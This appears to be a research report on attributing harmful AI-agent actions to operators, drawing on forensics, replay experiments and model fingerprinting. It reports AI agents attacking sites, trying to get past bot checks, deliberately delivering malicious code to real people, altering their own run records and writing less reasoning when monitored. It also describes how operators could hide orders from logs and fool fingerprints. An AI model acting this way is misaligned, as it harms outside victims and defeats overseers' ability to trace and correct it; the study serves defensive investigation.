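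The match is weak evidence of who ran the agents, though, because the test is public. To identify the operator, the researchers used a tag beginning with "oai", which appeared in more than 10,000 of the requests. Of the tagged requests, 99.6% used the combination of search terms that fitted the test question. The evidence of identity and purpose therefore came from the same requests, so it is less likely that two unrelated groups left it. An outsider could still have forged the tag, or used an OpenAI model to take the test.

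Cable and colleagues were more cautious about Library and Archives Canada, and did not confidently attribute the activity there to OpenAI. Agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911 had sent it 899 requests, 13 of which contained attempted attacks. The methods and dates did resemble those of activity that Transluce had attributed to the company.

| Target | Main activity began (2026) | Outsiders' published conclusion | Days between |
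|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | May 11 | OpenAI's agents | 123 |
| DSE Wiki | May 24 | OpenAI's agents | 103 |
| University of New Mexico | May 25 | Agents, with no direct link to OpenAI's | 121 |
| Data USA | May 28 | Linked to OpenAI's wiki agents | 118 |
| Library and Archives Canada | May 28 | Agents, not confidently attributed to OpenAI | 125 |
| US Department of Education | June 17 | Agents, many of whose requests carried an "oai" tag | 105 |
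| AIHW | June 20 | Linked to OpenAI's wiki agents | 95 |

Most of the delay came before anyone suspected that the spam, the odd packages and the failed break-ins were connected. The researchers reported on the wiki within about two weeks of finding the posts, and on RubyGems a week after that. A government that had just lost a naval base's fuel pumps would begin investigating at once, but it might start with the wrong kind of suspect, as the security firms did in May.

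### Records that no longer exist

Public records can show that agents visited a site without showing everything they did there. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) at the security company Asymmetric Security tested how much outsiders could learn in a short time. They spent 48 hours on the Australian case and related activity, using only public data. They could draw on earlier reports, so a team starting from nothing might need longer.

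They concluded that the agents' original task had probably been to research public health and other data, possibly as part of a test. One program that an agent had written for the AIHW data read 12 values from each matching row of a spreadsheet and returned their average. This suggests that the agent was probably answering a question, since a thief would normally copy the whole spreadsheet.

The team also found that agents had reached an AIHW system for preparing material before publication. Some requests returned data, but as far as the team knew, all of it was already public. On other websites, agents had looked for exposed configuration files. Those files would not have helped much with a question about prescriptions unless they contained a way to reach the data.

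Some of the agents' methods left records that had been erased or that outsiders could not open, so Majid and colleagues could not rule out access to sensitive data. This uncertainty matters more for assessing harm than for tracing origin. A few surviving requests may be enough to connect an agent to a known group, but even many harmless ones cannot show that the missing requests were also harmless.

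The wiki's records also had gaps, but the old site happened to keep a good history, which is largely why Von Arx and colleagues could study the agents' conversation. DSE Wiki kept every edit longer than 64 characters, so they could rebuild many pages that the moderator had deleted. Other sites had different rules, and a few deleted pages are permanently lost.

The targets' own logs might provide some of the missing evidence, but they do not necessarily show who the operator was. On October 5 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced the results of its own investigation. According to Bot Mutiny, the foundation found unapproved edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and automated traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May, but no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. The foundation said only that it "believes" OpenAI operated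 the agents.

Wikimedia had also set out to find OpenAI's agents in particular. That was reasonable after a month of reports about the company, but searching for one operator's known habits tends to miss other operators' agents. It may also lead investigators to attribute doubtful cases to that operator.

### Agents without a known operator

Public records may reveal little when no company comes forward, as two cases from October show. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describes agents that searched five archives of historical newspapers. It also describes two automated efforts to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner and so answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a published test for AI models. The purpose was fairly clear in the Garner case, but Transluce lists the model and the operator as unknown in both cases.

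In a third case, the investigators identified the models as versions of MiniMax, GLM and Grok, which come from three different developers. While taking published tests, the models had tried to register with the US Environmental Protection Agency and get past checks meant to keep out bots. Transluce did not establish that any of them got past the checks. The case weakens an argument that had worked well against OpenAI, because agents from several developers were now doing similar things for similar reasons.

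One of the models was GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face had used to investigate its own intrusion. The model is open-weight, so almost anyone could have been running that test.

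## What a seized computer shows about an agent's orders: the OpenClaw examination

If nobody admits to running an agent, and anyone could have downloaded its model, the best remaining evidence may be on the computer that ran it. Police might seize that computer, or an intelligence service might copy its disk. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied what investigators could find on a computer running OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. People install OpenClaw on their own machines and instruct it through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. It can run commands, edit files, send emails and control a web browser.

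OpenClaw is an office tool, but an attacker's agent needs the same parts: a model, instructions, a memory, tools and a way to receive messages. The operator in the CloudSEK case also gave orders over Telegram.

### How the study worked

Gruber and Hilgert first read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store data. They then installed it on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and performed known actions, such as sending it messages, adding calendar events and starting subagents (helpers that take over part of the main agent's work). They copied the whole disk after each action, compared each copy with the previous one, and filtered out changes that the operating system makes anyway. This let them tie particular files to particular actions. They also checked the files' contents against what they had told the agent.

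The researchers knew the agent's true instructions, so they could confirm what each record meant. But they did not try to hide evidence, whereas a criminal or a military unit would. They tested one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, did not examine the computer's working memory or network traffic, and did not check how long the records last. They did not time an investigation, but they released a tool that merges the logs, transcripts and configuration changes into one timeline. With an intact disk, an investigator could probably read the agent's recent instructions within hours.

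### What the disk contained

The examination starts with the agent's configuration. One file lists the model, messaging channels and permissions, and backup copies preserve earlier settings. Other files describe the agent's persona and safety limits. The disk also holds the keys for the model's provider, which could lead investigators to an account and the provider's logs. If the model ran on the seized machine, investigators would also have its weights and could try to identify them.

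The session transcript is the richest record. It includes the model's written reasoning if the provider supplies it, but some providers return only a summary and an encrypted version of the full text. Gruber and Hilgert still found the summaries from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash comprehensive and useful.

OpenClaw also stores knowledge in daily notes, a long-term memory file and a profile of the user. It instructs the agent to read the two latest daily notes when a session starts, so an instruction the agent saved on Monday can affect what it does on Tuesday.

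The communications are the best evidence of who gave the orders. A stored Telegram message includes the sender's display name, username and account number, and the time. These details identify the account, though someone else may have been using it. The transcript can also contain things the operator never saw, because with some models OpenClaw forwards only the final answer and hides the reasoning and tool calls. An operator could therefore honestly deny knowing about an action even though their own disk holds a detailed record of it.

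The transcript records each action as a tool call with the tool's name, its inputs and an identifier. The result has the same identifier, so investigators can match each attempted action with its outcome. Scheduled tasks and subagents have separate records.

### From a message to a deleted file

Attribution is the last phase and uses only records already recovered. Investigators work backwards from the harmful action. They find the tool call, read the reasoning that came before it, and look for what that reasoning refers to, such as a user's message, a saved memory or a scheduled task.

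Gruber and Hilgert sort actions into four classes. An action is directly instructed if the user asked for it outright, interpretively derived if the agent read it into an unclear request, and autonomously initiated if the agent started it by itself. It is indeterminate if the records are not enough to tell which of these applies. Suppose, for example, that the agent in the naval base case stopped the fuel pumps by deleting a settings file, pumps.cfg.

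| Class | Operator's message | Other records |
|---|---|---|
| Directly instructed | "Delete pumps.cfg from the base's server" | The reasoning restates the request, and the deletion follows |
| Interpretively derived | "Remove anything that shows we were there" | The reasoning notes that the agent had edited pumps.cfg and treats the file as a trace |
| Autonomously initiated | "Copy the base's fuel records" | The reasoning notes that the server's disk is full and picks pumps.cfg to make room |
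| Indeterminate | None survives | A log entry shows only that the agent deleted the file |

The deletion was directed in the case where the agent received a direct instruction, and undirected in the case where it was making room on a full disk. The case with the ambiguous message is harder to judge. An operator who wanted to hide a spying mission would be unlikely to want the pumps to stop, since that would bring in investigators, so the damage was probably undirected. But if the message had been "Make sure no ship can refuel tonight", the damage would clearly have been directed, even though the agent would still have had to work out which file to delete. The classes describe only how the agent got from a message to an action, so investigators still have to judge which harm the operator ordered.

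Two features of the records could mislead investigators. When the main agent hands work to a subagent, the subagent's transcript labels the assignment as a message from the "user", although no person wrote it. Investigators can correct this by tracing the subagent to its parent. Scheduled tasks can make an operator's order look like the agent's own decision. Gruber and Hilgert treat an action with no user message just before it as a sign of autonomy, but an operator may have set up the task a week earlier, so investigators have to find out who created it.

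### Missing, altered and planted records

When a session is deleted in OpenClaw, the program renames the transcript and removes it from an index but does not erase it, so an investigator can still read it. OpenClaw also keeps separate activity logs, but each time it starts, it deletes any that are more than 24 hours old. Investigators should therefore copy the disk before starting the agent, because starting it could destroy logs they need.

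While the logs survive, an examiner can check the transcript against them. A tool call that is in the logs but missing from the transcript suggests that someone edited the transcript. An operator who knows this can edit both. The agent might also tamper with its own records, as some agents did in the Hugging Face case.

The most serious gap is that OpenClaw does not store the model's complete input. It assembles that input from the conversation, the memory, several other files and general instructions, all of which may have changed by the time anyone seizes the computer. An operator could add an order to one of the files with a text editor, wait for the attack, and then delete the order. The transcript would not contain the order, and the attack might look autonomous. If a provider ran the model, the provider's session log might still contain the full input.

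In long sessions the model also works from summaries of its earlier steps, and a summary can distort the original task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, found an example in the July incident at AISI, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The summary misleadingly described real people as part of a simulation, using words such as "persona" and "sim". An investigator who had only the summary might think that AISI had set up these people as targets.

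A third party can also give the agent orders by planting an instruction on a web page that the agent reads. The planted text should appear in the transcript as the result of a tool call, which distinguishes it from a message sent by the operator. None of the four classes fits this case well, because the agent followed an order that its operator did not give. If the agent saved the planted text in its memory, that text could be mistaken weeks later for one of the agent's own notes. A guilty operator could also plant the instruction themselves and send the agent to read it, to have an excuse ready.

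### Replaying the agent

If the records leave doubt, investigators could run the agent again without the suspected order and see whether it still attacks. They would have to do this many times, because the same input can lead to different actions and one harmless run would prove little. Gruber and Hilgert found that a request for a reminder could make OpenClaw either create a scheduled task or edit a list of regular chores. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its Mythos 5 model took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs of the same hacking challenge.

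Replays work best when the model ran on the seized computer. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that hosted models' outputs vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because the arithmetic changes slightly with the number of requests the provider processes together. A local model replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time and used a fixed random seed. Investigators would still need the complete input.

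Shah's method looks for the step at which the agent committed to the harmful outcome. In one example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Blaming the step that issued the refund would be a mistake, because the agent had already decided. To find the point of commitment, Shah has the model redo its choice at each step many times and measures how often the bad outcome still follows. The point of commitment is the last step at which a new choice can still prevent the outcome. Investigators could then remove the planted instruction and run the agent again from that step. Shah validated the method on artificial cases with known answers, and it does not yet cover tools that have real effects.

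Restarting an agent can by itself change how it behaves. To control for this, Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restored a simulated retailer's office to its exact earlier state, then compared runs in which they changed one action with placebo runs in which they repeated the original one. Only 103 of 143 candidate runs gave stable enough results on restart to be usable. A naval base's network would be much harder to restore than a simulated office, so investigators would probably have to imitate the network's responses.

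Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI replayed their own incident. They took the summary that Mythos 5 was working from just before it submitted its malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue while another program imitated the internet. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run that included all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only three of 25 runs. This large effect suggests that replay can measure how much an instruction mattered.

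Replays can also show how often a model attacks without orders. The same researchers placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Suppose either model would carry out such an attack 90% of the time if ordered to (an invented figure). For Mythos 5, the likelihood ratio of an ordered attack to an undirected one would be 0.90/0.60, or 1.5, which would raise the probability of an order from 50% to 60%. For Opus 5, the ratio would be 90, which would raise the probability from 50% to about 99%.

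Such figures would be too precise to apply to a real case, because models may behave differently when they suspect a simulation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the incident. The newer Anthropic models attacked less often but were also more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested.

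### Whether the written reasoning reflects what drove the action

In the file deletion example, the agent's reasoning helped show whether it deleted the files to hide its traces or to clear space. This works only if the reasoning influenced the deletion, or at least describes what did influence it.

Several experiments suggest that an agent's written reasoning often influences its action. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), researchers gave an agent a history in which a file was locked and reasoning written for a version in which it was unlocked. A small model, Qwen3-8B, moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar test on 396 mismatched pairs of prompts and reasoning. The models gave a probability of about 60–67% to the action that matched the transplanted reasoning, and 13–17% to the one that matched the original prompt.

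However, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could often predict from a model's internal activity whether it would use a tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity to reverse the decision, the reasoning often justified the new choice. The timing may depend on the model. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a reasoning model's decision whether to intervene became easy to detect only near the end of its reasoning. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model may lean towards an action early and its reasoning may still change the decision.

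Mythos 5's reasoning could mislead an investigator about its orders. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it whether the open-source maintainer was real, it often replied that the test's designers had invented the maintainer as a target. It cited weak evidence, such as a file that many human programmers keep for their AI assistants. One answer concluded that "the designers must control it". A preliminary look at its reasoning found similar errors. A foreign government might mistake such passages for proof of an order, but AISI had given no such order. Reasoning that refers to an instruction is good evidence only if investigators can also find the instruction.

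An agent's written reasoning may become less useful as evidence as models improve. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. According to AISI figures reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten work could plan a simple file deletion and leave no reasoning about it on the disk.

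AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. An operator could use this to keep an order out of the record. AISI tested models only when they were explicitly told to omit something, so the result does not show how often they do it unprompted.

OpenAI has reported similar trends. In The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the company is quoted describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI says it expects the decline to continue as models become more intelligent, though it calls its measures imperfect. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told they were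 being monitored, and that some had tried to alter their own run records. The reasoning still revealed what the agents were doing in those cases, which is a reason to keep it.

The operator's message is therefore better evidence of an order than the model's reasoning. The reasoning is most useful when a message is ambiguous and investigators need to know how the agent understood it. If the reasoning doesn't mention an order, that is only weak evidence that there was none.

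### Records that a military system would have to keep

Gruber and Hilgert did not examine a military system, so what such a system would need is an inference from the gaps in OpenClaw's records. For the same examination to work, it would have to keep at least:

- the order as a person gave it, with the sender's identity, the time, and any later approval or cancellation
- the complete input to the model at each step, including memory, summaries and sensor data
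- the exact weights, software version and random settings, so that investigators could replay the agent
- the full reasoning, tool calls and results, including those of any subagents
- every change to the agent's permissions or stored instructions, and who made it

The system would also have to store these records where neither the agent nor its operator could quietly change them.

A military has good reasons not to leave such a file on a machine that an enemy might capture, and a small computer like those in drones may have little room for it. The military could keep the records at headquarters, but the victim would then have to ask for them and trust the answer. As a compromise, the military could encrypt the records on the machine and keep the key at headquarters. The victim would seize a file it could not read, and the military could release the key if it wanted to prove its innocence.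 If no second key could decrypt the file into a different text, the military could not rewrite the order after the attack.

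## Identifying the model: the Pangu and Qwen dispute and fingerprinting methods

Investigators who seize an agent's computer may find its model's weights on the disk, with nothing to show where they came from. AI companies already argue over similar questions, because a developer can take another company's open-weight model, train it further and present the result as original work. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused the Chinese technology company Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-14B in this way.

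### The accusation against Huawei

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE on June 30, 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, HonestAGI posted its analysis, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), on GitHub. The paper argued that Huawei had started from Qwen's weights and converted them to a different design. Qwen 2.5-14B uses all its weights for every word it processes, whereas Pangu is a "mixture of experts", which sends each word through only a few of many alternative blocks. A developer can turn an ordinary model into a mixture of experts by copying some of its blocks several times and training the result further, a process engineers call upcycling.

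The main evidence was a statistic that anyone with both sets of weights can calculate. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains four kinds of attention matrix (query, key, value and output). These are large tables of weights that control how the words in a text influence one another. The calculation works as follows:

1. Take one kind of matrix, such as the query matrix, from every layer.
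2. Calculate the standard deviation of each matrix, which measures how widely its numbers spread around their average.
3. Put these values in order, from the first layer to the last, to form a curve.
4. Rescale the curve so that only its shape matters. If one model has fewer layers, stretch its curve to fit.
5. Calculate the correlation between the two models' curves, which is 1 if they have exactly the same shape and around 0 if their shapes are unrelated.

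Suppose a model has four layers with spreads of 2, 3, 5 and 4. If somebody copied it and doubled every weight, the spreads would be 4, 6, 10 and 8, and their correlation with the original would still be 1. An unrelated model with spreads of 3, 2, 4 and 5 would have a correlation of 0.6 with the original, because the spreads in both models tend to rise in later layers.

For Pangu and Qwen 2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models from several families and found that most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. They also found that an Nvidia model that began as Meta's Llama 3.1-70B had almost the same curves as its parent, and that a Qwen model that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller one still strongly resembled the smaller model.

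Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on July 5. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab as saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". According to The Decoder, Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend hardware. By then HonestAGI's analysis had disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survived.

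HonestAGI had also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code, according to zhangxinyue (2025). Huawei replied that it had used other developers' open-source code in line with the relevant standards. The notice is weak evidence about the weights, because a team that trained its own model from scratch might still borrow Qwen's code. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) mentions a former employee who claimed that Pangu reused elements of Qwen. The former employee could have known this from working there, but outsiders had no way to check the claim.

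### How strong was the match?

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) recall in *modelDNA* that people argued about the correlation of 0.927 for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models. The number is less striking next to scores within the Qwen family, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. If Alibaba trained some of the high-scoring models separately, a similar training recipe can produce a correlation of nearly 0.9 without copying, and Huawei might have followed a similar recipe.

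The pattern across the four kinds of matrix is also odd. Yoon and colleagues write that further training typically changes the output matrices more than the others. If Huawei had started from Qwen and trained it extensively, the output matrices should have had a relatively low correlation, but they had the highest.

Twelve models are also too few to measure how often unrelated models match by chance. They form only 66 pairs, some of them related. Even if all 66 were unrelated, a test that wrongly matches 4% of unrelated pairs would have about a 7% chance of producing no false matches.

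Later work, however, has strengthened the case for the statistic. In *SoK*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) built LeaFBench, a benchmark of 149 versions of well-known models. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, report that HonestAGI's statistic recognised 99.2% of the derived models in LeaFBench, at a threshold where 1% of unrelated pairs would match. Shao and colleagues also cite an early version of Zhang's method, which uses different mathematics, as suggesting that a famous model, evidently Pangu, came from Qwen 2.5.

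The published evidence therefore suggests that Pangu inherited something from Qwen, but it does not settle the question, and Zhang and Goldstein still list Pangu's origin as unclear. Huawei could have made its denial more convincing by releasing copies of the model saved early in training, which might have shown whether the weights started as random numbers or as Qwen's.

HonestAGI made a confident accusation after only four days. A year later, Bin Adil and Aamir complained that no neutral party had been able to repeat the calculations during the dispute. Yet both companies had published their models' weights, and the victim of an attack usually can't expect to have those.

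### Comparing weights and activations

Someone who copies a model can disguise it by rearranging its weights without changing its answers, much as one could reorder the columns of a spreadsheet and update every formula that refers to them. A cell-by-cell comparison with the original would then find no resemblance. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, try to undo the disguise before they compare anything:

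1. They find the words that both models have in their vocabularies, and the row of numbers with which each model represents each word.
2. They search for the reordering and sign changes that make the two sets of numbers most alike.
3. They apply the same changes to the query and key matrices in every layer.
4. They calculate a similarity score that stays the same if somebody has rotated or rescaled a matrix, and average it over the layers.

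This takes less than 30 seconds on one graphics card. The method made no mistakes on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models, and no unrelated pair scored above 1.5 out of 100.

Other methods compare activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. One of them, REEF, gives two models the same texts and measures how similar their activations are. Zeng and colleagues found that REEF scored LLaMA's similarity to two versions of OpenLLaMA at 94 to 95 out of 100, although OpenLLaMA's developers had trained their models independently. An investigator who relied on REEF might have wrongly accused them of theft.

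The table gives the share of derived models that each method recognised at a threshold where 1% of unrelated pairs would match.

| Method | What it compares | Zhang and Goldstein, on LeaFBench | Zeng and colleagues, on their own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | Weights, after undoing disguises | – | 100% |
| MDIR (Zhang and Goldstein's method) | Weights, after undoing disguises | 100% | – |
| HonestAGI's statistic | Spread of the attention weights | 99.2% | – |
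| HuRef | Combinations of weight matrices | 94.3% | 86.7% |
| REEF | Activations | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| Gradient | How the weights would change in training | 37.4% | – |

AWM and MDIR each got a perfect score in tests run by their own developers, so an independent test would be more convincing. The results also depend heavily on which models are tested, as REEF's two scores show.

These methods can usually still identify a model after ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, even REEF identified every fine-tuned model. Identification is harder after much longer training. HuRef identified only half of the models that developers had trained on at least another 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while AWM identified all of them, including one trained on another 5.5 trillion. REEF identified none of the models that developers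 had shrunk by cutting out parts of the network.

Merging combines the weights of several models, usually as a weighted average. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can sometimes work out which models were merged and in what proportions. The creator of Monarch-7B mixed three models in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It needs a list of candidate parent models, and if a parent is missing from the list, the estimated proportions no longer describe the actual merge.

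Compression, which stores each weight less precisely, leaves the fingerprint largely intact. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 with the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. But Bin Adil and Aamir cannot always tell a heavily compressed copy from a lightly fine-tuned one.

No method that compares weights can detect distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers. The new model can imitate the old one without copying any of its weights.

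To test what a match means, Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models using two sets of random starting weights and two collections of text. Models with the same starting weights matched, but models that shared only their training text did not. A match under their method is therefore unlikely to come from shared training data alone.

Adding random noise to the weights does not disguise a model well. In another of their experiments, the match barely weakened even when the noise left a small Qwen model almost guessing on a knowledge test. An expert has better options, and Bin Adil and Aamir warn that published attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers had considered robust.

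A dishonest accuser might also fake a match. HuRef's result depends partly on which words the examiner uses in the calculation. *SELF* (2025) describes how to choose those words so that Qwen1.5-7B appears to match Llama2-7B, an unrelated model. A government that wanted to blame a rival could do the same with a captured model, unless a neutral laboratory chose the words.

### Questioning the model

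Investigators who cannot see the weights may still be able to question the model, for example if an attacker's agent replies to messages. They can then compare its answers with those of known models.

Asking a model its name is an unreliable way to identify it. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4 and that one of the Qwen models named DeepMind as its developer. This is another reason for caution when agents name their own developer, as those on RubyGems and the German wiki did.

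LLMmap sends a model as few as eight carefully chosen questions. A good question gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from one model even when its operator has given it different instructions or settings. False answers can be useful too, because models often give made-up details, such as the size of their training data, and these tend to differ between models. A classifier then compares the answers with those of 42 known model versions, and it identified the right version more than 95% of the time.

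LLMmap did much worse with modified models. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used it to trace 22 models to their parents, LLMmap ranked the right parent first for only 5 and in the top three for 11.

A rare ability shared by two models can be better evidence of copying than a general resemblance. In June 2024, critics showed that Llama3-V, a model from a group of Stanford students, was largely a copy of a Chinese model called MiniCPM. According to Zhang and Goldstein, the critics asked Llama3-V about rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing, which MiniCPM's developers had trained their model to read. An independently trained model would have been unlikely to be able to read them.

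Statistical tests check only whether the answers could have come from one particular model. *KBF* (2026) describes a test called IRIS, which flags an answer if it looks less typical of the claimed model than 95% of that model's own answers. The genuine model should therefore trigger a flag about 5% of the time. Suppose investigators collect 20 answers and five are flagged. The genuine model would produce five or more flags only about 0.3% of the time. This is below the test's 1% limit, so the investigators would conclude that they were talking to a different model.

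A result above the limit, however, does not prove a match. With only a few answers, the test may not distinguish two similar models. A fine-tuned copy of the claimed model may also fail the test because its answers have changed.

Similar answers do not prove that two models share weights. Zhang and Goldstein point out that models from different developers often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions. A distilled model gives similar answers by design, so questioning it may reveal which model it imitates, but not whether anyone copied the weights.

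### Leftover text and code

Often the victim has only what the model wrote, such as messages, notes and scripts. An authorship classifier learns patterns from samples of each model's writing and looks for them in this text. Shao and colleagues describe classifiers that count short sequences of letters, words and parts of speech. Investigators can use this method without querying the model or getting its operator's cooperation.

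This approach is vulnerable because a model's style depends on the text it has just processed. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, studied resellers that start a conversation with the model a customer has paid for, then secretly switch to a cheaper one. A classifier's detection score for DeepSeek fell from 0.97 to 0.72 when DeepSeek took over a conversation from Claude Sonnet, because it imitated the style of the earlier replies. When the substitute was Claude Haiku, from the same developer as Sonnet, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.54. Retraining the classifier on such conversations helped only with substitutes that had appeared in the training examples.

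This matters for AI agents because they work with long histories of web pages, notes and messages from other agents. Agents running on different models might start to write alike on a message board like those OpenAI's agents used. Long histories can also make a genuine model fail an identification test. Tian found that tests calibrated on fresh conversations in some cases rejected the genuine model every time.

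Tian's solution is to give the suspected model the same history and compare what it writes next with the disputed text. Investigators could do this only if they had recovered the history, perhaps from a session transcript on a seized disk.

Code offers similar clues, such as variable names, comments and the way an author handles errors. It probably gives a classifier fewer clues than prose does, because the programming language and the task dictate much of it. An attacker can also have a second model rewrite the code before using it.

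### Planted marks

A developer can make a model easier to identify by planting a mark in it before release. For example, the developer can train the model to answer a secret, meaningless phrase with a particular string, then later try the phrase on a suspect model. If the string is a random six-digit number, an unrelated model that answered with a random six-digit number would match it about once in a million tries. The test requires the secret phrase and a way to question the model.

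An attacker who finds the phrase can train the model not to respond to it. *KinGuard* (2026) avoids relying on a single phrase by training the model on a special collection of texts. The examiner gives the suspect model the first half of each text and compares how well it continues them with how well it continues texts outside the collection.

Planted marks have other drawbacks. Shao and colleagues note that a developer cannot add one to a model already in circulation. Zeng and colleagues warn that planting a mark can make a model worse, and that extensive further training may erase the mark. A distilled model would probably not inherit a secret response, since its training examples are unlikely to include the secret phrase.

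A watermark marks the text instead of the model. For each word the model generates, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then makes the model more likely to choose a green one. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 words of ordinary text should contain about 100 green words, and the probability of 130 or more is below one in 50,000. Anyone with the key can therefore check a fairly short message without access to the model.

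Yoon and colleagues point out that an attacker can remove such a watermark by having another model paraphrase the text, or can imitate the watermark to incriminate an innocent provider. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the software that adds the watermark.

Marks planted in a model could help to identify an operator. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) describes a system that generates a mark from a written description and adds it to a model. A developer could use a similar system to give each customer's copy its own mark. If investigators found one of these copies on an attacker's computer, the mark would identify the customer who had received it, though that customer might say the copy had been stolen.

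### Why a long list of candidates produces false matches

Suppose a test wrongly matches 1% of unrelated models, and investigators use it to compare a recovered model with 200 candidates. If none of the candidates is related to the recovered model, the test will produce two false matches on average, and the probability of at least one is 87%. The list could easily omit the real parent if it were a secret military model.

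Suppose that one of the 200 is the real parent, and that the test detects a real parent 95% of the time. The investigators should expect about one true match and two false ones. The likelihood ratio of a match is 0.95/0.01, or 95, but each candidate started with odds of 1 to 199, so a candidate that matches has about a 32% chance of being the parent. If the investigators had tested only one model, and had already given it a 50% chance of being the parent, the same match would have raised the probability to 99%.

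The strength of the correlation as evidence therefore depends on how HonestAGI came to suspect Qwen. A match would have been strong evidence if HonestAGI had noticed the copyright notice first and then compared Pangu with Qwen alone, but weaker if it had compared Pangu with every popular model until one matched. Yoon and colleagues do not explain how they chose Qwen.

A stricter threshold would reduce false matches. With a false-match rate of one in 10,000, a search of 200 unrelated candidates would produce only 0.02 false matches on average. But researchers would need to test many thousands of unrelated pairs to show that the rate was that low. Bin Adil and Aamir found no false matches in 107 difficult pairs, though a test with a false-match rate of 2% would also find none about 12% of the time. They describe their result as "no errors at this scale".

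A second test reduces false matches only if its errors differ from those of the first, and two methods that both compare attention weights may falsely match the same pair of models.

### From the model to its operator

Even a certain match identifies only the model. Its value as evidence about the operator depends on who could have run that model. Almost anyone could have run an open-weight model, and a thief can run a stolen one. A match is much better evidence against a state if the model exists only within that state's forces.

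Suppose investigators give a rival state a 20% chance of having operated the agent that attacked the naval base. They then find that the agent ran on an open-weight model that the rival uses in 60% of its operations and the other suspects use in 20% of theirs. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the probability that the rival operated the agent rises to 43%. If the rival had never shared the model, another suspect could have used it only by stealing it. If the rival used that model in 60% of its operations and the other suspects used a stolen copy in 1% of theirs, the ratio would be 60 and the probability would rise to 94%.

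The victim would need a copy of a secret model to recognise it, and might have captured one earlier or obtained one through spies. Without a copy, investigators could still compare the weights recovered from two attacks and conclude that the same model carried out both.

A military might also build its secret model by fine-tuning an open-weight one such as Qwen. The methods that best withstand fine-tuning would then match the recovered weights to Qwen, but they would also match thousands of harmless models built from it. To single out the military's version, investigators could subtract Qwen's original weights and compare only the changes. Bin Adil and Aamir report that separate fine-tuning runs usually change the weights in nearly unrelated ways, so a close match between the changes would point to one particular version. Models trained on overlapping data are the exception.

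Even then, the investigators would not know whether anyone had ordered the attack, because the weights would be the same either way.

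## Recovered drones: onboard AI in Ukraine and the flights into Poland in 2025

Investigators may recover a drone's computer, its weapon and a record of its route from a single wreck. Some of this evidence helps identify the operator, and some helps show what the operator ordered.

| Part | Possible clue to the operator | Possible clue to the order |
|---|---|---|
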